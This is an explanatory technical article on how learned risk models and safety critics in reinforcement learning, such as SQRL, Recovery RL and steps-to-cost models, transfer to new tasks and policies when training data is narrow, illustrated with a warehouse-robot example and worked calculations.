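# How learned safety and risk models transfer to new tasks and policies when their training data is narrow

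## What a learned risk model predicts, and how narrow data misleads it

A learned risk model uses an agent's current situation to estimate whether the agent is heading for failure. Engineers train it on records of earlier runs, some of which ended badly. A common reason for learning such a model instead of writing one by hand, given in *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), is that failures are easy to recognise but hard to specify in advance. Anyone can see that a robot has fallen over, for example, but few people could list every combination of posture and speed that ends in a fall. Problems arise when the agent gets a new task or a new way of behaving, because the old records may contain little information about the new circumstances.

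Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. For example, the agent might be a wheeled warehouse robot that carries crates from the shelves to a packing table. Its state at each moment is its position, its speed and the tilt of its load. It takes an action, here a steering and speed command, and ends up in a new state. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes, and may include some randomness. A trajectory (also called a rollout) is the record of states and actions in one run from shelf to table. Reward is the number designers assign to what they want, such as one point per delivered crate. Cost is the number they assign to what they want to avoid, here 1 if the robot tips over or drives off the loading dock and 0 otherwise. The states with a cost of 1 are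 the unsafe states, and reaching one ends the run.

A policy's state distribution is how often it visits each state while doing a task. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that gives later visits less weight, multiplying the weight by a fixed factor below 1 with each step. For the warehouse robot, a plain count is enough. Learning agents usually store their past experience in a replay buffer, from which the training program draws examples. Data is on-policy if it was produced by the policy being considered and off-policy otherwise, even if it came from an earlier version of the same agent.

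Researchers often grade a risk model by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose two failed runs have scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and three successful runs have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The failed run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it at 0.83. But a rule that stops the robot at any score above 0.6 would stop one run with the original scores and none with the halved ones.

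### Three numbers that go by the name of risk

When the robot rolls onto a narrow ramp beside the dock's edge, "the risk of this state" could mean the chance that it fails if the current policy stays in control. It could also mean the lowest failure chance that any policy could achieve from there, which might be close to zero for a skilled enough driver. Or it could mean the fraction of logged visits to that spot, by any robot, that ended in failure.

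Write F(π, s) for the chance that a run from state s under policy π reaches an unsafe state within some number of steps. The current-policy risk is F(π, s) for the π now running. The lowest achievable risk is the minimum of F(π, s) over all policies. Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction for reward, between the value of a state under one policy and its value under the best policy. The pooled failure frequency is an average,

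pooled frequency at s = w₁(s) · F(π₁, s) + w₂(s) · F(π₂, s) + …,

where w₁(s) is the share of recorded visits to s that came from policy π₁, and so on. Two things follow from the formula. The weights depend on who happened to visit the state, so the average can move even if no policy gets better or worse. And the result need not be the failure chance of any policy that ever ran.

These numbers agree at the extremes. A robot with two wheels over the edge is at high risk under any policy, and one in the middle of an empty hall is safe under almost any policy. The numbers differ between these extremes, where a risk model is supposed to be useful.

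### What can change, and what people use the model for

Engineers train the model on a source (a task and a policy) and then rely on it on a target, which can differ from the source in four ways that harm the model's predictions differently. The task may be new, such as delivering to the loading dock. The policy may be new because someone has updated the driving software. The dynamics may be new, as when the floor is wet and the same steering command has a different result. The unsafe states may also be new, for example if the warehouse has put a glass display where there used to be open floor.

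| Change | How often the robot visits each state | Current-policy risk | Lowest achievable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task | Changes | Changes if the policy behaves differently on the new task | Stays the same |
| New policy | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |
| New dynamics | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| New unsafe states | Changes little until the policy adapts | Changes | Changes |

In practice, a new task nearly always brings a new policy, since a robot with a different goal drives differently. New unsafe states are a special case, because the old labels then describe the wrong event. Engineers can sometimes relabel the old logs if they show which runs passed through the spot where the display now stands. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this case in their Safety Q-functions method, which transfers a risk model from an easier task to a harder one with the same definition of an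 unsafe state.

The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how the risk model is used. A safety filter blocks or changes an action when the model scores it as too dangerous. The model is typically a safety critic, which scores a state and a proposed action by the discounted chance of later failure, so distant failures count for less. The size of the score matters because the filter compares it with a threshold. The kind of risk being scored matters too. A filter based on the current policy's risk blocks manoeuvres that a better policy could complete safely, while one based on the lowest achievable risk allows manoeuvres that only a near-perfect policy would survive. Adding a filter also changes the robot's policy, strictly speaking, because it changes which actions the robot carries out.

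Some designers instead feed the risk estimate to the policy as an extra input. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) does this with a steps-to-cost model, which gives each state a probability distribution over the number of steps until an unsafe state. A policy that is still learning can adjust to estimates that are consistently too high or too low, so this use should tolerate such bias better than a filter does.

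An alarm calls a person when the risk score passes a threshold, but does not change the robot's actions. It needs the risk under the current policy, and its errors are false alarms and missed failures. A test-case finder picks the starting situations in which a policy is most likely to fail, so that engineers can focus limited testing on them. Only the order near the top of its list matters much. Scoring a situation 0.4 when its true risk is 0.1 does no harm if the truly dangerous situations still come first.

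### Poor coverage

Training data is narrow when it includes few of the states and actions that people will later use the model to assess. Coverage is the extent to which the data includes them.

Give the warehouse two routes. Route X is a wide aisle and route Y is the ramp by the dock. In the training data 99% of the visits fall on X and 1% on Y. On X the model's estimate is off by 0.01 on average, because it has learned from plenty of examples there, and on Y it is off by 0.5. An engineer who checks the model on fresh runs of the same task finds an average error of

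0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0149,

or about 0.015, which looks excellent. Then the packing table moves, and 60% of the visits now fall on Y. The model is the same and so is its error on each route, but the average is

0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.304,

about twenty times as large. The original check could hardly have warned anyone, since it drew on the same 99-to-1 split as the training data.

How bad can this get? Let e(s) be the model's error in state s, and let p_source(s) and p_target(s) be the probabilities of visiting s before and after the change. The target error is the sum of p_target(s) · e(s) over all states. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_source(s) gives

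target error = Σ p_source(s) · [p_target(s) / p_source(s)] · e(s).

This identity, target error as source error weighted by a ratio of probabilities, is also the starting point of *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026). Now replace the ratio in every term by its largest value, C, and the result is the coverage bound:

target error ≤ C × source error.

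In the warehouse, the ratio is 0.4/0.99, or about 0.4, for route X and 0.6/0.01 = 60 for route Y. So C is 60 and the bound is 60 × 0.0149, or about 0.89. The bound exceeds the true figure of 0.304 because it also multiplies the error on route X by 60, although visits to X have become rarer. C can never be below 1, as Chen and colleagues note for their version of the ratio, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

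Theorists call this kind of number a concentrability coefficient, and *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) traces the first version to work by Munos in 2003. According to *Learning from Sparse Offline Datasets via Conservative Density Estimation* (2024), many results assume that the coefficient is bounded, and training can become unstable without this assumption.

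Suppose the new task also uses a route Z that the robot never took during training. Then p_source is zero on Z, the ratio is infinite, and the bound doesn't limit the target error. The bound should be uninformative here, because the model's error on Z could be 0 or 1, and no amount of testing on the source task would show which.

A weaker guarantee still holds. If the error in any state is at most 1, the target error cannot exceed the source error plus the share of visits that has moved. A task that sends 5% of visits to Z and otherwise keeps the old proportions can add at most 0.05 to the error. In the earlier example, 59 percentage points of the visits moved from X to Y, which gives a bound of 0.015 + 0.59, or about 0.605. In this case it is tighter than the coverage bound of 0.89, but still twice the real error.

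A designer can also keep C finite by restricting the new policy's actions. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) proves that a bounded coefficient exists for policies that take only actions the data-gathering policy took with at least some minimum probability. This restriction prevents the robot from taking actions missing from the old data, which is a problem if the new task requires them.

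Real models may do better than the ratio of probabilities suggests, because they generalise. A network trained on swaying loads in the aisle may recognise one on a ramp it has never seen. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) defines C in a way that allows for this. It compares a predictor's squared Bellman error under the target policy's distribution with its squared Bellman error under the data's distribution, and takes the worst ratio among the predictors the learner could have chosen. (The Bellman error is the mismatch between a prediction at one step and the reward plus prediction at the next.) This ratio can stay finite even when the data leaves some states unvisited, provided that no available predictor is right on everything visited and wrong elsewhere. Whether that holds for a particular neural network has to be tested, which is the main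 reason for running transfer experiments.

How much coverage a dataset needs depends on its use. Chen and colleagues mostly require coverage of only the best policy, because their learner only has to find that one. Older theory required coverage of all policies, which they consider often unrealistic. A risk model that must work for any future policy is closer to needing that broader coverage.

Choosing actions by their predicted risk creates a further problem, because it favours actions whose risk the model underestimates. Chen and colleagues give a small example with rewards. One action has a true average reward of 1 and the other has 0, and every observation carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The data contains N − 1 observations of the good action and one of the bad action. A learner that picks the action with the higher observed average loses at least 0.075 in expectation,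 however large N grows, because the single observation of the bad action is 1 or higher at least 15% of the time and the good action's average falls below 1 half the time. A robot that prefers the ramp because its one recorded crossing went well is making the same mistake. They describe a remedy called pessimism, which subtracts a penalty that grows as the number of observations shrinks, so that rarely tried actions look worse. For a risk model, this means treating unfamiliar states as dangerous, which guards against false confidence but also blocks many harmless actions.

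### Labels that depend on what the policy does next

A state has no single correct value for current-policy risk, because whether the robot fails after leaving that state depends on how it drives from there. So far we have assumed that each state has one correct answer, which the model may or may not have learned.

Suppose a careful policy has a 1% chance of failing at each step and a random policy has a 20% chance. Over ten steps, the careful policy fails 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of the time, and the random policy fails 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89.3% of the time. If the training data contains equal numbers of runs from each, a model that sees only the starting state will learn the average, 49.4%. That is about 40 percentage points too high for the careful policy and 40 too low for the random one. Even a million runs of each would not fix this, because the model would only estimate 49.4% more precisely.

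The mixture changes further along the stretch because random runs fail sooner. After five steps, 95% of the careful runs are still going but only 33% of the random ones, so careful runs make up 74% of the records at that point. Over the remaining five steps, the careful policy fails 4.9% of the time and the random policy 67.2%, while the pooled failure frequency is 20.9%. The bias therefore varies from state to state, so no single correction factor will remove it.

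The coverage bound does not prevent this error. Both policies start from the same state, so the ratio of probabilities at that state is exactly 1. If the model outputs the pooled frequency, its error on the pooled data is zero, and the bound is 1 × 0 = 0. Yet the estimate is wrong by 40 points for whichever policy takes over. The bound assumes that e(s) stays the same when the policy changes, but a new policy changes the correct answer and therefore the error.

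Srinivasan and colleagues observe that a safety critic can become "too pessimistic" if its training data includes the random policy from the start of learning, because even a cautious action may look unsafe when risky actions came after it. They therefore train on runs in which the critic already screens the actions. Mani and colleagues instead train on the agent's experience under many policies, because a model fitted to one policy's runs may overfit the narrow region that policy visits. Both concerns are valid, since more varied data reduces the error from poor coverage but can increase the error from labels that belong to other policies.

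In the warehouse example, suppose the engineers are worried about route Y and send a driver that acts at random over the ramp a few thousand times. The model then has plenty of data on Y, but almost all of it shows what happens when a bad driver is on the ramp. The model will probably rate the ramp as far more dangerous than it is under the robot's real policy. A filter built on that model may keep the robot off the ramp altogether.

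How much this matters depends on how much the policy can influence the outcome. Mani and colleagues defend pooling with the example of a car in the wrong lane of a two-lane road, which is unsafe whatever policy is driving. That seems right for states where F(π, s) is high for nearly every π, because averaging then does little harm. It is less convincing for the ramp, where the outcome depends on the policy's skill. A model that sees the last few seconds of driving, and not just one state, might also avoid part of the problem, since jerky steering would identify the random driver and let the model learn a separate prediction for each of the two drivers. That works only if the new policy resembles one in the data.

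### How failures disappear from the data

Training data can also become narrow on its own as the agent learns. As the policy improves, it stops visiting dangerous states, and its runs stop ending in failure. This is the purpose of training, but it leaves a risk model with too few of the examples that matter most for learning to predict risk.

Suppose a robot fails in 20% of its runs at first and in one run out of 1,000 later. A replay buffer that holds the latest 1,000 runs contains about 200 failures early on and about one at the end. A buffer that keeps every run does only somewhat better. After 1,000 early runs and 99,000 later ones, it holds about 299 failures in 100,000 runs, or 0.3%, and two thirds of those failures come from a policy the robot no longer uses.

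Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) gave an early description of the problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They studied deep Q-networks, agents that use a neural network to estimate the total future reward of each possible action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. They argue that a large penalty for catastrophes works only while the catastrophes remain in the replay buffer, the store of past experience the agent trains on. Keeping all past experience only delays the failure, because the states that the learned policy avoids become a vanishing share of the training data. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so training on safe states can overwrite what it learned about dangerous ones, which would not happen if the agent stored a separate value for every state. The agent then returns to the dangerous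 states, fails, and has to learn to avoid them again.

The demonstration is a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, moves left or right by 0.01 per turn with some random noise, and earns a reward equal to its position. If it moves past either end, it falls off and the episode ends. A trivial policy solves the game by moving right when the player is low and left when it is near the top. The network quickly finds a good policy, but with further training it collapses into always moving right, because the reward rises in that direction and the recent data contains few examples of falls.

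The paper's remedy is a separate risk model, called a fear model, with its own memory. Whenever the agent fails, the last few states before the failure go into a danger buffer, and the earlier states of that episode go into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on batches drawn half from each, so every batch includes examples of danger. The training program then subtracts the model's output, times a constant, from the agent's estimate of future reward. On Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Simply drawing catastrophes from memory more often brought no improvement, and the paper concludes that the agent needs the notion of a danger zone around the failure. The zone also has to be long enough. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some runs with a short zone went badly, and in those the fear model predicted danger only in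 the last five moves, too late to recover. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Seaquest, the agents scored higher but failed about as often as before.

All of these tests kept the agent on the task it was learning, so they show that a separate memory can prevent forgetting but don't measure transfer. The paper's theory touches on transfer in an appendix, which bounds the fear model's error after a policy update by its error under the old policy plus the total difference in how often the old and new policies visit each state. This bound works like the weaker guarantee described earlier. It is reassuring when each update is small but offers little when someone swaps in a different policy altogether.

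Sampling dangerous and safe states equally also inflates the risk scores when danger is rare. If dangerous states make up 1% of those the agent actually visits, a state with a true 1% chance of danger gets a score of 50%. The sampling doesn't change how states rank, so an alarm or a test-case finder can still work with a suitable threshold, but the score is not the probability of danger.

The danger buffer poses a more stubborn problem. Its contents come disproportionately from the period when the agent drove worst, and some of those states were dangerous only because of how it drove then. Mani and colleagues do the opposite in one part of their design. For on-policy algorithms, their buffer discards samples from older policies and keeps those from policies similar to the current one. This makes the labels more accurate for the current agent, and it also removes the old failures from the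 buffer.

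## A safety critic trained on an easier task and kept for a harder one

A robot that learns a dangerous task from scratch has to fail many times before it can predict its own failures. Safety Q-functions for RL (SQRL), proposed by Srinivasan and colleagues in 2020, lets the robot do most of that failing on an easier source task, where failures do less harm. There it learns a policy together with a safety critic, which then screens its actions while it learns the harder target task. SQRL was an early statement of the idea that a learned model of danger can transfer between tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues compare the approach to the way children learn to stand and walk, with many small falls, before they run. These failures could come from a simulator, a slow-moving robot, sessions with a person standing by, or records of past accidents.

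The source and target tasks have the same states, actions and definition of an unsafe state, but their rewards, dynamics and starting states may differ. Srinivasan and colleagues call the critic task-agnostic because its training never uses the reward. This slightly overstates its independence from the task, because the critic predicts failure under a particular policy, and the source reward shaped that policy.

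### From recorded failures to blocked actions

A classifier trained on labels for single moments could recognise a robot that has fallen, but it would say little about one that is about to fall. SQRL therefore trains the critic with a Bellman equation, which ties the score at one step to the score at the next:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · average of Q(s′, a′).

Here I(s) is 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The score is 1 in an unsafe state, and in any other state it is γ times the average score one step later. Training repeatedly moves the network's output towards the right-hand side of the equation, so high scores spread backwards from each failure to the actions before it.

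The critic then acts as a safety filter that removes actions scoring above a threshold ε. Suppose the policy would choose three steering commands with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the critic scores them 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30. With ε = 0.1, the filter removes the last command and rescales the others to 62.5% and 37.5%. Real robots have a continuous range of actions, so the implementation draws a set of candidates, discards those that score above ε and picks among the rest according to how likely the policy was to choose them. If every candidate scores above ε, the robot takes the one with the lowest score. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that such actions typically steady the robot but limit the reward it can earn in the rest of the run.

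During pre-training, the program favours actions that score just below the threshold, because their outcomes give the most information about where the boundary lies. The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), also rewards randomness in the policy, which helps the robot reach a wider range of states.

Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained policy, with the filter on from the first step. A penalty on high-scoring actions gradually trains the policy to stop proposing them. The published fine-tuning algorithm updates the policy and its penalty weights but leaves the critic frozen. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes a safety layer that can adapt alongside the policy.

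### What a threshold of 0.1 lets through

SQRL's default discount factor is 0.7, so a failure that is certain to happen k steps ahead scores 0.7 to the power k. A threshold of 0.1 is therefore much looser than a 10% limit on the chance of failure.

| Steps until the failure | Score if the failure is certain | Chance of failure at which the filter blocks the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 14% |
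| 3 | 0.343 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.168 | 59% |
| 6 | 0.118 | 85% |
| 7 | 0.082 | Never |

An action certain to end in failure seven steps later scores 0.082 and passes. In the navigation task, where the discount factor is 0.65, an action certain to end in failure only six steps later also passes.

Missing a failure seven steps away is less of a problem if the robot can still avoid it later. The filter checks again at every step, so it blocks the actions that lead to the failure once the failure is six steps away. But the filter would intervene too late for a loaded warehouse robot that needs eight steps to brake before the edge of the dock.

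The filter can also miss small risks that accumulate. A policy with a 4% chance of failing at each step has a 98% chance of failing within 100 steps. But its discounted score is about 0.085 in every state, which is below the threshold, so the filter never intervenes.

Srinivasan and colleagues tune the threshold and the discount during pre-training, because tuning them on the target task would involve failures there. The settings therefore suit the source task, and a target task that involves more speed or weight may require more warning before a failure. Changing the threshold affected behaviour as intended. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2.

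### The safety theorem and its assumptions

The paper includes a proof that every policy the robot passes through while learning the target task has a discounted failure probability below the threshold. It rests on four assumptions, which Srinivasan and colleagues make for the analysis and not for their experiments:

- The critic is exact for every state and action in its experience.
- An action that can lead straight to an unsafe state does so with a probability above the threshold.
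- Every safe state offers some action that can lead to another safe state.
- The pre-training data covers every state and action that the robot meets during fine-tuning.

The proof is by contradiction. To exceed the limit, a filtered policy would at some point have to take an action that leads straight to an unsafe state with a probability above the threshold. An exact critic would have given that action a high score, so the filter would have removed it.

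The coverage assumption assumes away the problem of narrow data. Combined with the assumption that the critic is exact, it means the critic has no error anywhere the target policy goes, so any coverage bound holds trivially. The coverage assumption is also hardest to satisfy when transfer would be most useful, because a harder task tends to take the robot into states that the easier one never required. Srinivasan and colleagues list unfamiliar queries to the critic as future work, and a later method, Conservative Safety Critics, deliberately overestimates risk for this reason.

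The assumption about unsafe transitions is also strong. It requires every dangerous action to be dangerous enough to block, which rules out the policy with a 4% risk per step. Even when the assumption holds, the discount can let a dangerous action through. An action with a 12% chance of immediate failure satisfies the assumption but scores only 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084, so it passes the filter. For the argument to hold with the default settings, every dangerous action would have to fail at least 14% of the time.

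The list doesn't require the dynamics to stay the same, but the paper defines the critic's correct values by the source dynamics. A critic that is exact under those dynamics can be wrong on a floor with more grip, so the theorem gives little support for transfer between different dynamics.

### Why the critic trains on recent runs

Srinivasan and colleagues train the task policy on a large replay buffer and the critic on a small one that holds runs from the latest filtered policy. Training the critic on the robot's whole history would create the mixture problem from the previous section, because early reckless behaviour would make cautious actions look dangerous. The method has to limit this effect while still giving the critic examples of danger. In a test on a simulated quadruped, this approach, which the paper calls online training of the critic, led to steadier pre-training with fewer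 falls, and to higher reward during fine-tuning. Srinivasan and colleagues credit the higher reward to a less pessimistic critic.

The argument against old data is weaker if the next action in the Bellman equation comes from the current policy instead of the record. When the program reads that action from the record, an old reckless move raises the risk score of the careful step before it. The program can instead keep only the recorded change of state and use the current policy to choose the next action. The old run then still provides information about the environment, but the target for the careful step no longer includes the reckless move. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) computes the target this way and keeps all of the critic's past data. The labels then don't have to come from the old policies, though the recorded runs may still cover some states more than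 others.

SQRL's implementation also draws fresh next actions, but from the policy without the filter. Its critic therefore predicts failure for a policy that can take actions the filter would block, whereas in the theory the filter keeps screening future actions. Srinivasan and colleagues made this change because the critic is so pessimistic early in training that it rejects most safe actions. The predictions in the code will usually be higher than those in the theory, which makes the filter more cautious than intended, but the gap should shrink as the policy learns to propose safer actions.

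### Three transfers to nearby tasks

The experiments used three simulated tasks. One was the navigation task with the lava pits. In the other two, a four-legged robot called Minitaur had to run without falling, and a five-fingered robot hand had to turn a cube without dropping it.

| Task | Source | Target | Result while learning the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Reach a goal past two lava pits | No specific change listed | About 1% falls |
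| Quadruped, speed | Run at 0.3 m/s | Run at 0.4 m/s | About 5% falls, roughly a third of the unconstrained rate |
| Quadruped, friction | Normal foot friction | 25% more foot friction | Described as successful, without a separate fall rate |
| Cube | Quarter turn | An extra eighth of a turn | Fewest drops, but lower performance than the unconstrained learner |

The unconstrained learner was ordinary SAC, pre-trained on the source task and fine-tuned on the target without a safety critic. Its performance often dropped suddenly when it tried new, unsafe behaviour, while SQRL learned more steadily. On the cube task, however, Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could be too cautious. The hand dropped the cube less often, but partly by sacrificing how well it turned the cube.

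The target tasks were close to the source tasks. The quadruped kept the same body and sensors and ran a third faster, and the hand turned the same cube a little further. The states in the target tasks probably overlapped heavily with those from pre-training. For navigation, the environment details don't include what changed, so the 1% figure is weak evidence of transfer. Another quadruped experiment varied foot friction and the masses of the body and legs, which somewhat strengthens the evidence for transfer across small physical changes.

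The results also don't show how accurate the critic was on the target task, because Srinivasan and colleagues counted failures and measured reward but did not compare the critic's scores with what happened afterwards. SQRL had a better starting point than the unconstrained learner, because its initial policy had learned under the filter. The reduction in falls may therefore come partly from that policy and partly from the critic. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could give both learners the same starting policy and switch on the filter for only one.

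How engineers use a critic can matter as much as how good it is. Thananjeyan and colleagues gave SQRL and several other methods the same pre-trained critic. Their own method, Recovery RL, hands control to a separate recovery policy whenever the critic's score is too high. In simulation, its ratio of successes to failures was 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best method. A method's low failure count is therefore a poor measure of its critic alone.

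The researchers also tested how much pre-training mattered, on a task where a robot arm had to pull out a block without toppling others. Performance dropped sharply when they didn't pre-train the critic and recovery policy, but much less when they pre-trained both and then froze them. About 1,000 recorded steps of pre-training data were enough for good results, although the main experiment used 20,000. This is encouraging for frozen critics, but the data came from the same environment as the test. The researchers had also collected it by guiding the arm towards the block and adding noise when toppling was likely, which gave good coverage of the relevant dangers before learning began.

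### When the robot or the ground changes

New dynamics are a harder test than a new speed target, because they can change the correct risk estimate for every policy. In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) write that learned risk measures do not transfer easily to new environments. Their method trains a critic on records from several environments with different dynamics to find initial weights that a few training steps in a new environment can turn into a good critic. It then adapts the critic using a dataset from the new environment that is 10 to 100 times smaller than the training sets. Across five simulated domains, including ones with a pole of altered length and partly disabled legged robots, this cut failures during learning by up to half.

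In one illustration, when the gaps in a maze's walls moved, a critic trained on simply pooled data adapted much more slowly than the one prepared for adaptation. Luo and colleagues also favor an initially pessimistic critic, since it prevents failures at the start and becomes less pessimistic as it trains on the new policy's runs. This depends on continued training, because a frozen critic would stay pessimistic.

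*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares a newer safety critic with another failure predictor, SafeFall, in tests where outside forces disturbed the robot. The critic gave an average of 30 steps' warning on flat ground and 25 on uneven terrain, while SafeFall gave 12 and 17. These averages cover only the failures that each model predicted.

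Another way to cope with changed dynamics is to leave the risk model alone and adjust its threshold. Yu, Liu and Turk (2020), in *Protective Policy Transfer*, train a task policy that moves the robot forward and a protective policy that keeps it upright. A safety estimator predicts how well the robot will do if it takes one more step with the task policy and then switches to the protective policy. This estimate is closer to the lowest achievable risk than SQRL's score is, because the policy that takes over is trained to keep the robot upright.

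On the target task, the robot begins with the protective policy in full control. The program gradually lowers the threshold for staying with the task policy until the robot has an unsafe trial. It then lowers the threshold for returning to the task policy until another unsafe trial occurs, and keeps the best settings it found. The search involves at most two unsafe trials. It can correct scores that are too high or too low overall, but not an estimator that ranks a dangerous state as safer than a harmless one.

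Yu and colleagues tested larger changes than Srinivasan and colleagues did. They moved three robots to a different physics simulator with a delay in sensing and control, and also altered the masses of two of them. A fourth robot, a quadruped trained on flat ground, had to climb shallow steps with weaker motors. It earned a reward of 1,282, compared with 475 for a policy trained only under randomised physics. A more thorough search for thresholds increased the reward on every robot but caused an average of 7 to 10 unsafe trials.

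Much of this success probably comes from the protective policy rather than the estimator. On the three robots that changed simulator, the protective policy lasted 75% to 100% of the maximum run length in the target simulator, while the task policy lasted 15% to 30%. Standing still is less sensitive to differences in physics than running is. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that other problems may not have such a reliable fallback.

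In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) transfer a guide policy rather than a risk model. They train the guide to move around safely while random noise or an adversary disturbs its actions, then use it to supervise a student that learns the target task. The student acts until it incurs a cost, and the guide takes over for the rest of the run. They prove that a guide that is safe under a wide enough range of dynamics around those of the source task will also be safe on the target task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the possible target dynamics lie within a bounded range and that target states map onto source states without losing information about cost. It does not guarantee that such a robust guide exists.

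In the experiments, the robot's mass and friction each varied from half to one and a half times their original values. In the simplest environment, an ordinary guide had a worst-case cost of 805, while one trained with action noise had a cost of 3.2. Yet in the worst dynamics, one type of student supervised by the noise-trained guide had an initial cost almost three times that of a student that learned from scratch. In a second environment, with a heavy robot on a slippery floor, a guide trained with the same noise level made the student's training almost completely safe from the start. Zubia and colleagues explain that a very cautious guide can be safe itself and still be a poor teacher, since a policy that does nothing is safe almost everywhere.

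### A critic for whole manoeuvres

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, offer a different solution to the problem of labels that depend on the policy. Their agent chooses between options, which are fixed behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next junction on the left. The critic estimates the probability that the agent will complete an option safely:

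P(option safe from s) = average of P(step safe) × [β + (1 − β) × P(option safe from s′)].

Here β is the probability that the option ends at the next state, s′. The agent then chooses each option with probability proportional to its original preference times this score, so risky options become less likely without a hard threshold.

This equation has no discount, so a failure that is certain to happen seven steps ahead counts in full if it falls within the option. Danger after the option ends does not count, so a drive that ends safely at a junction with no safe exit would get a perfect score.

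The correct score also doesn't depend on how the agent chooses between options, because each option's behaviour is fixed. A different high-level policy changes only which situations appear in the data. Ascari and colleagues can therefore pre-train the critic on runs from any high-level policy without the mixture bias that worried Srinivasan and colleagues. But their method requires options designed in advance and hand-written rules for the safety of each step. Their experiments also assume correct rules and noise-free sensors.

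The test environment was LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, where the agent had to avoid pedestrians and, on one of two maps, a military zone. With a pre-trained critic, the agent had almost no violations on the larger map. On the smaller map, the agent sometimes repeated its last move regardless of the action it selected. There, the pre-trained critic reduced violations by 99% compared with a standard method that penalises unsafe behaviour, while a critic that learned alongside the policy reduced them by 80%.

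The pre-trained critic supervised a policy that was still learning and could differ from the one that produced the critic's data. But this is an easier test than it would be for SQRL, because here a change of policy does not change the correct scores. Ascari and colleagues did not test the critic on a new task or map. Each map had its own critic, one fixed starting point and one fixed goal, and the critic's only inputs were the agent's coordinates and whether it was school time. On another map, the same coordinates would refer to a different street. A new goal on the same map would have been a fairer test of transfer, since the critic's scores depend very little on the agent's goal.

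## A steps-to-cost model trained on many versions of the agent

Mani and colleagues' method, Safety Representations for Policy Learning (SRPL, ICLR 2025), trains a steps-to-cost model on runs from many versions of the agent, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues limited their critic to recent runs. Mani and colleagues use this broader data to keep the model from overfitting to the region one policy visits, and they expect it to make the model useful on new tasks as well.

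### How a recorded run becomes training data

After each run, the program labels every state with the number of actions the agent took from there before it reached an unsafe state, up to a fixed horizon. If the agent reached no unsafe state within the horizon, the label is the horizon itself.

Suppose the horizon is 8 steps and the warehouse robot drives off the dock after 10. The program groups the labels into bins of two steps, so the model predicts four numbers.

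| Steps before the fall | Label | Bin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7–8 |
| 7 | 7 | 7–8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5–6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3–4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1–2 |

The last bin holds both a fall seven steps away and no fall at all, so the model can't distinguish them.

For each state, the network outputs a probability for every bin. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct bin. For the state three steps before the fall, the loss is 0.51 if the model gives the 3–4 bin 60%, and 3.0 if it gives that bin 5%. Over many records, the average loss is lowest when the outputs match the observed frequencies. Suppose the robot passed the same spot in ten runs. It fell within two steps in two of them, after three or four steps in three, and not within the horizon in the other five. The best output is then 20%, 30%, 0% and 50%. This is the pooled failure frequency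 from the first section, broken down by when the failure came, so it still depends on which policies supplied the runs.

Suppose another run reaches its time limit when the robot is one step from the edge and rolling towards it. The record contains no failure, so every state gets the label 8, including the last one. Statisticians call such a record censored, and methods for survival data would treat the last state as "at least one step" from failure instead of safe. Only states within one horizon of the end can be mislabelled like this, but that is 40 states in a 100-step run with a 40-step horizon.

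For Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, Mani and colleagues used a horizon of 80 steps in bins of 4, which gives 20 numbers per state. They used a horizon of 40 steps on their other tasks. In a driving task, smaller bins worked better, and longer horizons helped up to about 50 steps. Any fixed horizon misses dangers that lie beyond it. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent that enters the track cannot avoid that state, but the model would rate the entrance as safe because the failure is beyond the horizon.

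### An input to the policy instead of a filter

The policy receives the model's output as an extra input, so it has to learn from reward and cost how to respond to it. A 30% chance of failure in the next few steps might require braking, while a 30% chance near the end of the horizon might require only a small change of course, and a single risk score would not distinguish the two.

Retraining the risk model changes the policy's inputs, even if the robot is in the same place. The researchers could retrain the risk model more often than they updated the policy when they used on-policy algorithms, which hold the policy fixed while collecting new runs. Frequent retraining destabilised training with off-policy algorithms, which changed the policy at every step, so the researchers retrained the risk model much less often in those cases.

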